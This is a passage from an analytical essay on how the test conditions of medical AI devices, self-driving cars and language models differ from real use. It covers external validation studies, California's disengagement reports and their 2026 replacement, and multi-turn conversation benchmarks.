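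That is 84%, compared with the 44% of AI devices for which Windecker and colleagues found no reported clinical study. The two audits used different criteria, so the figures don't show that AI vendors are more open, but they do make it hard to argue that AI vendors are unusually secretive. Anyone proposing a disclosure rule for AI devices alone needs a further argument that AI is more sensitive to changes in operating conditions than, say, a surgical mesh. The audit of the 50 devices is also a problem for supporters of compulsory disclosure in general, because those vendors already had a legal duty to publish and mostly hadn't met it.

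### Research models at hospitals that did not train them

Finding out whether the missing conditions matter requires testing the same system in more than one place. Some early evidence came from researchers who trained imaging models at one hospital and tested them at others. AuntMinnie's *How well does imaging AI perform in the real world?* describes one such project, in which performance fell significantly at three of five test sites.

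Wu and colleagues ran a similar experiment alongside their audit. They used a leading design for reading chest X-rays to train three models to detect collapsed lungs, one each on patients from the National Institutes of Health in Maryland, Stanford in California and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. They then tested each model on patients from all three sites. Every model did substantially worse on patients from the sites it wasn't trained on. The Stanford model's performance dropped by almost 10%, according to *Are Medical AI Devices Evaluated Appropriately?* (2021), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI.

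Performance also differed more by race when models were tested at a new hospital. Among patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, the model trained there scored 0.024 higher for white patients than for Black patients, on the scale where 1 is perfect. For the two models trained elsewhere, the differences were 0.043 and 0.109. A company that tested only where it had trained its model would have seen the smallest of these gaps.

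Wu and colleagues attribute the drops to differences in patient demographics between the hospitals. That is plausible, but hospitals also differ in equipment, technicians and how sick their patients are. The experiment shows that site matters for this kind of model, but not which feature of a site is responsible, because all of these change together from one hospital to another. It also used research models trained at a single hospital, which should do worse elsewhere than a product trained on data from many hospitals.

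In two systematic reviews, most models did slightly worse at a new site, and between a fifth and a quarter lost more than 10%. *Radiology artificial intelligence* found 77 studies that allowed a direct comparison between performance on the researchers' own data and performance at an outside institution. The average drop was 6%, with results ranging from a 4% improvement to a 44% loss, and the loss was 10% or less in 60 of the studies. In the other review, cited in *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists*, 80% of algorithms did worse on outside data and 24% lost more than 10%.

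These were mostly research models from before 2020 or shortly after, and today's commercial products may be more robust. Researchers who do external validation may also have better models. But more recent reviews of research models in other fields still find widely varying results. In *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus*, studies with external validation had a pooled sensitivity of 90%, slightly below the 92% in studies without it. The prediction interval, which estimates where a new study's result would fall, ran from 32% to 99%, so a buyer's own result could be far from the average.

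How much accuracy a model loses also seems to depend on what changes. Among the models covered in *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, one brain-imaging model's accuracy rose from 96.4% to 98.2% at a hospital in Jammu, India. The accuracy of a handwriting and movement model fell from about 82% to between 38% and 65% when researchers tested it on a language left out of its training data. A vendor would lose little by omitting the Jammu test from its documents, but omitting the language test would hide a problem that could make the product useless.

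The spread is also why the number of test sites matters. Suppose a device does much worse at one hospital in five, and a vendor picks its test hospitals at random. A vendor that tests at one hospital has an 80% chance of missing the problem. With four hospitals, the median among the devices for which Lin and colleagues found a figure, the chance is 41%, and with ten it is 11%. Real vendors don't choose at random and are more likely to pick large academic hospitals with good equipment, so their chance of missing a problem is probably higher.

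### Epic's sepsis models

Commercial products are harder to study because outsiders need access to a hospital that uses them. Epic's sepsis tool has had more outside scrutiny than most, partly because hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and others published the best-known outside test of the first version in 2021. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that in this test the tool had an AUC of 0.63, well below Epic's own figures, caught 33% of sepsis cases, and was right in 12% of its alerts.

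Abulibdeh and colleagues add that the tool raised alerts for 18% of all patients in that study. At the study's rates, it would flag 180 of every 1,000 patients, of whom about 22 would have sepsis and 158 would not. About 44 more patients would develop sepsis without an alert. Even if the study had reproduced Epic's published score, a hospital could not have worked out these numbers from it, because the score measures how well the model ranks patients, not how many alerts staff will have to deal with.

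*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that scores in outside tests of the first version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, which equals the best score Epic reported. Epic's figures may well have been accurate for the hospitals where it obtained them, but they were a poor guide to results at other hospitals.

Some of the variation comes from how researchers score the model. The model makes repeated predictions during a hospital stay, and an evaluator can score each patient by the highest prediction or score every prediction separately. Researchers also define sepsis differently. Two evaluations can therefore disagree even if the model works equally well in both hospitals, which is a reason to report the scoring method alongside the number of sites.

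When Wong and colleagues tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 hospital stays at four health systems, it roughly matched the company's own results, so performance in practice does not always fall below a vendor's figures. One possible reason for the improvement over the first version is that each hospital trains the second on its own data, whereas the first applied the same fixed coefficients everywhere, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. If the first version's tests failed to account for differences between hospitals, local training addresses that by changing the product instead of documenting the limitation. But Epic also switched to a more flexible kind of model and a standard definition of sepsis, and no study has separated the effects of the three changes.

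Although the model scored well, Wong and colleagues found that most of its alerts were wrong, that the number of alerts burdened staff, and that performance varied considerably between the four health systems. Even for this product, whose performance held up, they recommend that each institution validate the model locally rather than rely on results from elsewhere.

### Photographs that the system would not read

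A system can also fail by giving no answer, and a test on clean data will not show how often that happens. The standard example is Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) reports a study of its use in 11 clinics in Thailand.

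Nurses photographed patients' eyes, often in rooms they couldn't darken properly. As a precaution against wrong answers, the system did not grade photographs below a set standard of quality. In the first six months it rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%. Patients whose images it rejected had to see a specialist, which could mean travelling to another clinic on another day. Slow internet connections caused further delays because the software ran on a remote server.

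Rejected images don't lower accuracy as researchers normally calculate it, because the calculation leaves them out. Suppose the system detects 90% of cases in the 79% of images it accepts, and that disease is equally common in the rest. It then detects 71% of cases among all the patients who came to be screened (0.79 × 90%). The cases in the rejected images can be found only if those patients make the second trip.

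The vendor could remedy this fairly easily by publishing the share of images its system rejected in testing, along with who took them, with what camera and in what kind of room. A clinic could then at least see that a rejection rate from a specialist eye hospital might not apply to it. A better test would have had nurses take the photographs, but that requires a prospective study, and most vendors of cleared devices have not reported one.

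Differences between countries can affect the advice a system gives as well as the images it receives. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, as an example of poor performance. Its recommendations agreed with clinical decisions 33% of the time in Denmark and, for stomach cancer, 12% of the time in China. This is weaker evidence of poor performance than it looks, because doctors in different countries follow different guidelines and the figures don't measure whose choice was better for the patient. A hospital would still want to know that the system had learned from doctors who practise differently from its own.

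### Recalls

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined whether devices without clinical studies were recalled more often. It covered the 903 devices in Windecker's audit, 43 of which had been recalled. Companies recalled 2.6% of the devices with a reported clinical study, 7.8% of those whose vendors said they had done none, and 7.2% of those whose vendors did not say.

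Much of the threefold difference could have other causes. Products that combine software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, against 2.1% for software alone, and a recall for a faulty part has little to do with whether the vendor tested the algorithm on enough patients. After adjusting for this and other characteristics, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device with no reported safety problems had a 3.7% chance of being recalled within a year if it had a clinical study, 4.9% if it did not, and 5.4% if the vendor did not say whether there was one. The uncertainty ranges overlap almost entirely, each starting at about 1% and ending between 13% and 19%.

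Vendors that said nothing about a study look about as bad here as those that admitted no study took place. Buyers who treated silence as an admission would not have been far wrong, but the silent group had only 13 recalls, which is weak evidence for a general rule.

Recalls are also a crude measure of the harm that untested conditions might do. A device that misses more cases on one make of scanner may never attract a complaint, because a diagnosis the software failed to suggest can go unnoticed. The most common type of problem reported among the recalled devices, affecting 12 of the 43, was use that differed from what the manufacturer expected. A retrospective study on stored images could not have revealed those problems, because it has no users.

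## Self-driving cars: what California's disengagement reports recorded

From 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars on its public roads to report disengagements, the moments when a car stopped driving itself because something had failed or because a person had to take over for safety. The companies had to describe the conditions in which their cars failed, which makers of medical devices mostly don't have to do for their products. They didn't have to report the conditions in which the cars drove without failing, so outsiders couldn't calculate how often the cars failed in rain, in heavy traffic or on a particular kind of road. In April 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) replaced the reports with different ones.

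### What companies had to report

Every company with a permit to test autonomous vehicles, with or without a person in the driver's seat, had to report disengagements. Section 227.50 of the California Code of Regulations, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, defined a disengagement as a deactivation of autonomous mode when the car's technology failed or when safe operation required the test driver to take immediate manual control. For a car with no driver, a deactivation counted if the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required it.

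Each company filed an annual report covering the 12 months to 30 November. For every disengagement it had to give:

- the type of road (interstate, freeway, highway, rural road, street or parking facility)
- whether a driver was in the car, and whether the car could operate without one
- who started the disengagement (the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger)
- the cause in plain language, including any part played by weather, road surface, traffic, construction, emergencies or collisions.

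The company also had to report how many miles each car had driven in autonomous mode each month. The DMV enforced the filing requirement. Kaizr, for example, temporarily lost its licence because it had tested on public roads without submitting a report (Crowe, 2021, *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*).

### Failures sorted by condition, miles lumped together

A company's overall disengagement rate is a weighted average like the one in the clinic example, with miles in place of patients. If the company drives $m_c$ of its $M$ miles in condition $c$ and has $n_c$ disengagements there, the rate is

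$$R = \sum_c \frac{m_c}{M} \cdot \frac{n_c}{m_c}$$

California's reports gave the total miles driven ($M$) and, for some conditions, the number of disengagements ($n_c$), but never the miles driven in each condition ($m_c$). If a company reported 30 disengagements in rain, readers couldn't tell whether it had driven 300 miles in rain, which would be alarming, or 300,000, which would be impressive.

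The disengagement form had no separate entry for the time of day, the car's speed or the difficulty of the route, although a company could mention them when describing the cause. Companies also did not have to state their operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is designed to work. The California Code of Regulations' *Definitions* listed geographic area, type of road, speed range, weather and time of day as parts of that domain. Each company chooses its own domain and may reasonably limit it to dry suburban streets, but the annual total counted a mile there the same as a mile in central San Francisco.

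The count also depended on how readily the test driver took over. When a cyclist wobbles, one driver might take over immediately, while another waits a second and finds that the car handles the situation. The first driver records more disengagements with the same software but is probably safer on a public road. A company could have lowered its count by telling its drivers to wait longer.

Companies counted disengagements differently. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) calls them a "messy statistic" for this reason. It says that Apple changed its method partway through a year. For six months Apple reported every kind of disengagement, including ordinary software warnings, and then it began tracking only significant ones and produced much better numbers. The DMV later described the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones,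 which is broader than the wording of section 227.50.

In Crowe's table for 2020, the average distance per disengagement ranged from about half a mile at Valeo, which drove only 49 miles, to nearly 30,000 miles at Waymo. Waymo's cars were very likely better, but a 60,000-fold difference is hard to attribute to the cars alone.

The reports excluded simulation, private roads, tests in other states and any driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs to offer its cars for public use, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). A company that did well enough to launch a commercial service therefore did not have to report disengagements that happened while its cars served ordinary customers.

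### Driver assistance and Tesla's missing miles

The rule applied only to systems that can do all of the driving, at least in some conditions, which the engineering body SAE International classifies as Levels 3 to 5. At Level 2, the car may steer and brake, but a person has to supervise it constantly. The rule's old wording explicitly excluded driver-assistance systems that need constant human control or monitoring, as shown in the California DMV's *Express Terms*, a marked-up draft of the new rules.

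Tesla did not have to report on "Full Self-Driving" because it is a Level 2 system. *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles* (Goytia, 2026) reports that the company has logged only 562 autonomous test miles in California since 2016, and none after 2019. Nearly all of those miles seem to come from two months of testing with four cars. According to Consumer Watchdog, an American advocacy group, Tesla's report on that testing listed 550 miles and 182 disengagements, or about one disengagement every three miles.

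Tesla's software was in use on the road despite a zero in the table. Goytia describes a San Francisco Bay Area service that Tesla called a "robotaxi", in which human drivers used Full Self-Driving. The state classified it as a chauffeur service, and California's disengagement data did not record those drivers' corrections of the software.

A reasonable argument for excluding driver-assistance systems is that their users are supposed to take over often, so a count of takeovers would reveal little about failures. But the exclusion meant that two cars could make the same trip, each with a person at the wheel ready to intervene, and only one company would have to report disengagements. The requirement depended on what the system was designed to do, and the company knew most about that.

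Tesla's zero was still informative because it showed that the company had not run the test. As in the earlier example with three scores, that was useful to know by itself, and interpreting it required no adjustment for traffic or weather. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had repeatedly said that a driverless service in California was months away, but the company had not applied for any permit beyond the most basic one, which requires a safety driver. "The reality is that regulators are ready, and they are not," a law professor who has advised the DMV told Goytia.

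### Nuro's last report

The final set of reports covered December 2024 to November 2025 and more than 9 million test miles. Consumer Watchdog compared three companies in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go 700 Miles*.

| Company and period | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox, final reports | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo, final reports | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
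| Nuro, final reports | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |
| Nuro, previous year | 210,544 | 103 | 2,044 |

Nuro was about to supply the technology for a robotaxi service with Uber. Consumer Watchdog, which was campaigning against Uber's ballot measure to limit liability, called it "frightening" that the companies would go ahead after so little testing with such poor results.

Nuro's disengagement rate roughly tripled, from 0.49 to 1.55 per 1,000 miles. With counts this large, chance is a very unlikely explanation unless the disengagements came in clusters. But the increase doesn't show that the software got worse, because testing on harder roads could also have caused it. To use invented rates, if Nuro's cars disengaged once every 5,000 miles on easy roads and once every 400 miles on hard ones in both years, moving most of the testing to hard roads could produce the totals Nuro reported.

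| | Previous year | Final year |
|---|---|---|
| Miles on easy roads | 184,000 | 65,000 |
| Miles on hard roads | 26,500 | 92,500 |
| Disengagements on easy roads | 37 | 13 |
| Disengagements on hard roads | 66 | 231 |
| Total disengagements | 103 | 244 |

In this version, the software is exactly as good in the final year as in the year before, but the share of hard miles rises from 13% to 59%. A company preparing to launch in San Francisco might well make such a change. The totals would also be the same if Nuro had kept its routes but its software had become three times worse everywhere, or if its test drivers had become three times as quick to take over.

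To tell these explanations apart, a reader would need to know:

- how many miles Nuro drove in each year by type of road, traffic, weather and time of day, in the same categories as its disengagements
- whether it changed its instructions to test drivers or its method of counting
- which version of the software each car was running.

The first of these would let anyone compare miles of similar difficulty. Nuro could also have tested directly whether its software had become worse by running the old and new versions on the same routes. The road types in the actual reports can't show this. If 231 of the 244 disengagements had happened on city streets, the explanation could be either worse software or more city driving.

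Waymo's figures show the same difficulty over a longer period. It averaged 29,945 miles per disengagement in 2020 and 19,234 in the final reports, a fall of more than a third. By then it was running a commercial driverless service in California, so its technology had probably not deteriorated. By the same measure, Zoox appears three times as good as Waymo. When the DMV announced the final reports, it warned that they were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies", but it published all the companies' reports together every year, and people used them to make such comparisons.

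### What companies made of the figures

Companies complained about the reports and also used them in their publicity. Waymo (2019), *An update on Waymo disengagements in California*, announced that the company had halved its disengagement rate to 0.09 per 1,000 miles, and said that the reports helped the state understand how well a self-driving car was doing its job. Two years later, in a statement quoted by Crowe, Waymo said that the metrics had "limited value" for assessing its technology or distinguishing it from other companies'. It argued that its rate in any one year couldn't predict real-world performance because it tested different vehicles and software in different places and for different purposes.

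Waymo had the best figure in California when it made this complaint, so it was not excusing a poor result. Cruise, then owned by General Motors, had the second-best figure. Cruise had also called the reports misleading, but in the same week it published a blog post pointing out that it had gone the last three months of 2020 without a reportable disengagement.

The law firm Fenwick, in *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road*, adds the more worrying objection that the metric rewards companies for testing in easier conditions. A company that drives in fog to find out what goes wrong will look worse than one that waits for clear weather. If companies responded to that incentive, the reports would have made the tests less like real use. There is no direct evidence that they did, and the missing mileage data that makes the incentive possible also makes this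 hard to check.

Fenwick also objects that companies had little guidance on how to describe a disengagement, and that the metric favours road tests over simulation. The metric is also volatile when a company reports few disengagements. AutoX, a Chinese company, came third in 2020 with 20,367 miles per disengagement, based on only two disengagements. One more would have cut its score to 13,578.

People kept using the disengagement figures, despite warnings that they were a poor measure, because they had nothing better. Claims Journal (2020) called the figures a "selective snapshot", but also the only standardised measure of the technology.

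### The rules adopted in April 2026

The DMV first planned to expand the disengagement reports. Its marked-up draft included a monthly report with the exact location, the software version, and a primary and secondary cause for each disengagement. The causes were to be chosen from a list that included weather, lighting, traffic and animals. The report would also have counted every time a test driver thought it appropriate to take over. It would still have divided the miles only into those with a driver and those without.

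The California DMV dropped the plan after public consultation. Commenters wanted to avoid what the department's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* calls the overreporting of routine deactivations unrelated to safety, and the department agreed. It removed disengagement reporting altogether because, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), the reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

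The department announced the adoption of the new rules on 28 April 2026, in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The text is in California DMV's *Order to Adopt*. Companies that test cars now have to file these reports every month:

| Report | What counts | What the company must record |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A malfunction stops the system from reliably doing its share of the driving, and a test driver takes over in response | Time, coordinates and causes, such as software, weather, traffic, construction or other road users |
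| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a travel lane and can't continue until a person drives it, on the spot or remotely | Time, coordinates, speed limit, length of the stop, attempts to move the car, and whether it blocked emergency vehicles or railway tracks |
| Hard braking | The system brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and loses at least 3 metres per second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | Time, coordinates, the kind of object the system thought it was braking for, its distance and closing speed |
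| Miles travelled | All autonomous miles on public roads, for each vehicle | Whether the company drove them under a permit for testing with or without a driver |

Companies must also send the DMV their federal crash reports. Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice when a self-driving car breaks a traffic law, and the company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours. The reports in the table became compulsory only 120 days after the rules took effect, so there is little experience with them yet.

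Some of these changes are clear improvements. Cars measure their own braking, so a cautious test driver no longer makes a company look bad on that measure, although the 35 mph threshold excludes many of the slower streets where pedestrians are common. Outsiders can use the exact times and coordinates to look up the road and weather for each failure. Companies also have to report a system failure even if a simulation predicts it would have been harmless.

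But the company still has to judge whether a takeover was a response to a malfunction. If a test driver steps in early because the car is approaching a cyclist too fast, one company might call that degraded performance and another a precaution. Depending on that judgment, Nuro's 244 disengagements might be reported as 200 system failures or as 20. The new mileage report also has the same main defect as the old one, which is that it doesn't break down the miles by road, weather, traffic or time of day.

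The new rules cover operating conditions in more detail at the permit stage. Before a company can test an ordinary car without a driver, it must complete 50,000 autonomous miles with a driver "throughout the operational design domain". For heavy trucks, it must complete 500,000 miles, and the tests must cover "all conditions" in which the system is meant to operate without a driver. The requirement for cars does not include that phrase.

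The mileage requirement sets no minimum for any single condition. If fog accounts for 0.2% of driving in an area and a company's tests match that mix, the company will have driven 100 miles in fog when it reaches 50,000 miles in total. The requirement also sets no maximum number of failures, although the DMV reviews the company's data and can ask for more. Nuro's final year of testing would have met the threshold three times over. Tesla's 562 miles are about 1% of the threshold, and Goytia reports that the company questioned the need for any minimum.

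Applicants must also identify the common conditions in which their car can't drive reliably. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) justifies this requirement by pointing to the state's rainstorms, wind and fog, which can arrive quickly. The disclosure provides part of a statement of test conditions, but it doesn't cover how much testing the company did in the conditions it claims the car can handle. The company sends it to the DMV and may black out confidential business information before anyone else sees it.

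Encounters with emergency vehicles are uncommon but important. The department's 2025 proposal would have made companies describe how they had tested their cars' responses to these vehicles, including the methods, results and number of tests. The final rules only require a company to certify that it designed the system to detect and respond to emergency vehicles.

### A power cut and stopped school buses

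Some conditions are so rare that a company can drive a great many test miles without encountering them. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent remote staff a request for confirmation first. With so many signals out at once, the requests piled up, cars stood still in the road, and Waymo suspended its service. A test at a single dark junction would probably have gone well, but the company had not adequately tested how a whole fleet would handle hundreds of them on the same evening.

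Cars encounter stopped school buses more often, but still on a tiny share of their miles. In autumn 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, repeatedly recorded Waymo cars illegally passing its buses while children could have been crossing. Waymo issued a software recall in December.

California's disengagement reports would not have included either problem, because the first arose in a commercial service, which was exempt, and the second in another state. The new rules are somewhat better. The February announcement listed immobilisations in commercial services among the events that companies would have to report. The form has a field for whether several cars from one company were stuck within 50 metres of each other, but none for the cause, so a reader would have to work out from the time and place that the lights had failed. A car that waits for advice from remote staff and then drives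 on by itself may not count as immobilised. If a car passes a stopped school bus in California, its maker could now receive a notice, but only if a police officer sees it happen.

### Two readings of the repeal

An opponent of compulsory disclosure can point out that California required it for more than a decade. Companies filed their reports and the DMV published them, but the department concluded that it had learned little about safety from them. Companies quoted the numbers in good years, and campaigners and journalists used them to rank companies despite the department's advice. Lawmakers had asked for the wrong information and readers misunderstood what they got, which is close to what Ben-Shahar and Schneider would have predicted.

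The other reading is that California required companies to disclose the wrong thing. The DMV replaced one annual report with several monthly ones, which it probably wouldn't have done if it had lost faith in disclosure. It objected to the reporting of routine takeovers that had no bearing on safety. The missing mileage data was at least as serious a defect, because even a perfect count of dangerous failures is hard to interpret without knowing where the car was driving.

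The second reading fits the DMV's decision better, but it doesn't show that a well-designed rule would have worked. California has never required companies to break down their miles by condition, so nobody knows whether they would do it honestly or whether readers would use the result. Companies would probably object. The DMV dropped a plan to make operators of self-driving trucks list their routes after they complained that the list would be burdensome to maintain. Competitors could also use a detailed breakdown to work out where a company planned to launch next.

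A coarse breakdown would reveal much less. The old form already sorted disengagements into six types of road, and companies presumably have records of where their test cars drove. If the DMV had asked for miles in the same six categories, readers could at least have compared Nuro's disengagement rate on city streets from one year to the next.

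## Language models: clean test prompts and real users

A language model's operating conditions come mostly from its users, who choose what to type, what to leave out, how many messages to send, which language to use and what to do with the answer. In a typical test, the designers fix all of this in advance by writing one complete prompt and scoring one reply. A medical trial and several experiments with simulated users have measured how much results change when the designers don't fix these choices.

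### Ten medical scenarios and 1,298 people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 1,298 UK adults, run between August and October 2024. The researchers paid each participant £2.25 to imagine having the symptoms in one or two of ten written scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

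Three doctors wrote the scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions worth considering. A participant who named any one of those conditions was marked correct, so the scoring was fairly generous.

Three groups used a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group supplied 600 responses.

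Given the full text of each scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies that just under half of its responses did so.

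Bean and colleagues read the transcripts of 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with a message that left out necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Two users described symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, the chatbot recommended both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

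Two kinds of test that a vendor might run instead would have given little warning of users' poor results. The first was a set of 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions. Models' scores on these questions were largely unrelated to how well users did. For some conditions, models scored above 80% while fewer than 20% of their users gave the right answer.

The second test replaced the participants with a language model playing a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, so the test showed that conversation reduces accuracy. But it greatly understated the loss, and the simulated patients' accuracy in a given scenario had no relationship to that of real people. A vendor relying on simulated patients would not have known which scenarios were likely to cause problems for real users.

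The trial also differs from real use. People in pain may describe their symptoms better than someone working from a script, or worse if they are frightened. They also have more reason to try hard than a volunteer earning £2.25. The three models are far weaker than those on sale in late 2026. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether people using them will do any better.

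### Splitting up the lost 61 points

Raman and colleagues used this trial for the decomposition described earlier, in which accuracy falls from 95% to 83%, 64% and finally 34%. (They refer to the users as patients, but these are the same volunteers.) They write the whole gap as a sum of contributions, one for each assumption $a$ that holds in the test and fails in use:

$$R_D(f) - R_B(f) = \sum_a \Gamma_a$$

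The first two contributions depend on the order of the changes because the conditions interact. A doctor describing a case over several messages would probably put the decisive symptom in the first one, so splitting up the description might do little harm. A lay person might never mention that symptom unless asked.

Two conditions with two settings each make four possible tests. The decomposition uses three of them, leaving out doctors' prompts delivered over several messages. The table shows how the split would change with each of two invented scores for that test.

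| Order of the changes | Points lost to lay wording | Points lost to several messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay wording first, as reported | 12 | 19 | 31 |
| Several messages first, if the missing test scored 90% | 26 | 5 | 31 |
| Several messages first, if the missing test scored 70% | 6 | 25 | 31 |

A vendor that could afford only one improvement would choose differently depending on which row was correct. Raman and colleagues recommend using the decomposition only as a rough ranking of what to test next, and trusting a large contribution when it stays large in several orders.

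Raman and colleagues calculated the last 30 points by subtracting the trial's 34% from the 64%, because nobody ran an experiment that changed only who made the final decision. The 30 points therefore include the effect of the human decision and of anything else that differed between the trial and the calculation that produced the 64%.

The transcripts offer a partial check on the 64% figure. Bean and colleagues searched them and found that the models had mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, which is close. Users then named one about half as often, so many relevant conditions do seem to be lost after the model answers.

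Part of that loss was due to the models. They suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of the suggestions were right. Of the conditions users put in their final answers, 39% were right. Users chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance, with little to tell them which to prefer. A model that asked better questions and ranked its suggestions might recover some of the 30 points, though only a test with people could confirm it.

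Professionals can also fail to benefit from advice they like. Raman and colleagues describe a trial by Abaluck and others in which health workers reconsidered their diagnoses and test orders after a model commented on them, and judged the notes they wrote with its help to be better. But they did not get better at giving tests, such as those for malaria, to the patients who needed them.

### Facts that arrive one message at a time

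The medical trial can't separate a model's trouble with conversation from a person's trouble with describing symptoms. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues at Microsoft and Salesforce separated the two by giving models the same facts either all at once or in pieces. They took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into short fragments. In one arithmetic problem, the first message asks how long until a boy is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages give the number of snowballs he makes in an hour, how many he wants and how fast they melt.

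A second language model played the user and revealed at most one fragment per message. The team ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, database queries, arithmetic and summaries. Scores were on average 39% lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once. (This is a proportion of the original score, so a model that started at 90% would fall to about 55%.)

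The rewording could have caused the drop, so Laban and colleagues also gave the models all the fragments as a list in a single message. Scores were then 95% of the original scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 90% on the original arithmetic problems, 89% on the lists and 64% when the fragments came one at a time.

Most of the decline was in consistency. The team ran every conversation ten times and compared good runs (the 90th percentile) with bad ones (the 10th). Scores in good runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models tended to answer before they had all the facts, guess at the rest and then stick to those guesses. Someone who gets the right answer in one conversation could therefore supply the same facts in another and get a wrong one, and an average score won't show this inconsistency.

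The simulation is artificial, partly because few people release exactly one fact per message. Laban and colleagues think it understates the problem, because each simulated user stays on topic and always supplies everything the model needs. The conference version, *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026), adds that a model got credit for its best answer at any point in the conversation but had only one attempt at a complete prompt. The simulation may also overstate the problem, because the simulated user's job was to reveal fragments, while a real person may notice a wrong guess and object. Bean and colleagues saw some participants steer a chatbot away from its mistakes.

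The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on newer models, from GPT-5 onward, and found that the accuracy drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%. On Python programming, some models lost only 10% to 20%.

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, then made the conversations harder by having simulated users also correct earlier details and switch tasks, with six such changes per conversation. The last message always returned to the original benchmark question, so the researchers could score the final answer with the benchmark's answer key. The table gives the accuracy for one complete prompt and then for the changing conversation.

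| Model | Arithmetic | Database queries | Search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99% → 80.5% | 80% → 71% | 65% → 57% | 86% → 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% → 82% | 75% → 72% | 51% → 40% | 86% → 84% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5% → 79.5% | 75% → 68% | 55% → 52% | 86% → 72% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5% → 78.5% | 76% → 53% | 36% → 15% | 76% → 76% |
| GPT 5.1 | 98% → 82% | 72% → 66% | 49% → 34% | 72% → 0% |

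The arithmetic column is the most striking, since every model solves these primary-school problems almost perfectly from a complete prompt. GPT 5.5 did no better than GPT 5.1 once the user started changing things. The small drops in software repair mean little because there were only 50 tasks, and GPT 5.5 solved just three fewer.

GPT 5.1's zero in software repair is partly due to the test's limit on tool use. Tack and colleagues allowed each model 100 tool uses per message, and GPT 5.1 kept running out. They raised the limit to 200 for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, which hit it more often. A reader who saw the results without the limits would conclude that DeepSeek copes perfectly with a changing user and that GPT 5.1 can't cope at all.

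Several teams have looked for the cause, partly because it determines whether vendors can fix the problem. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models can still do the task but misread what the user wants. *Found in Conversation* (2026) supports the view that the problem can be fixed, reporting a training method that recovered 75% to 100% of the performance lost on arithmetic.

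But the cause varies by product. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) applied the design to systems that look up documents before answering, using 750 questions. For some systems, much of the loss came from rewording the question as a set of clues, before any conversation took place. Two products with the same drop could therefore need different fixes, and a vendor would need the single-message control to know which fix applies.

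Cost is a weak excuse for skipping this kind of test. Laban and colleagues put the price of all their simulations at about $5,000.

### Patients' follow-up questions and managers' requests

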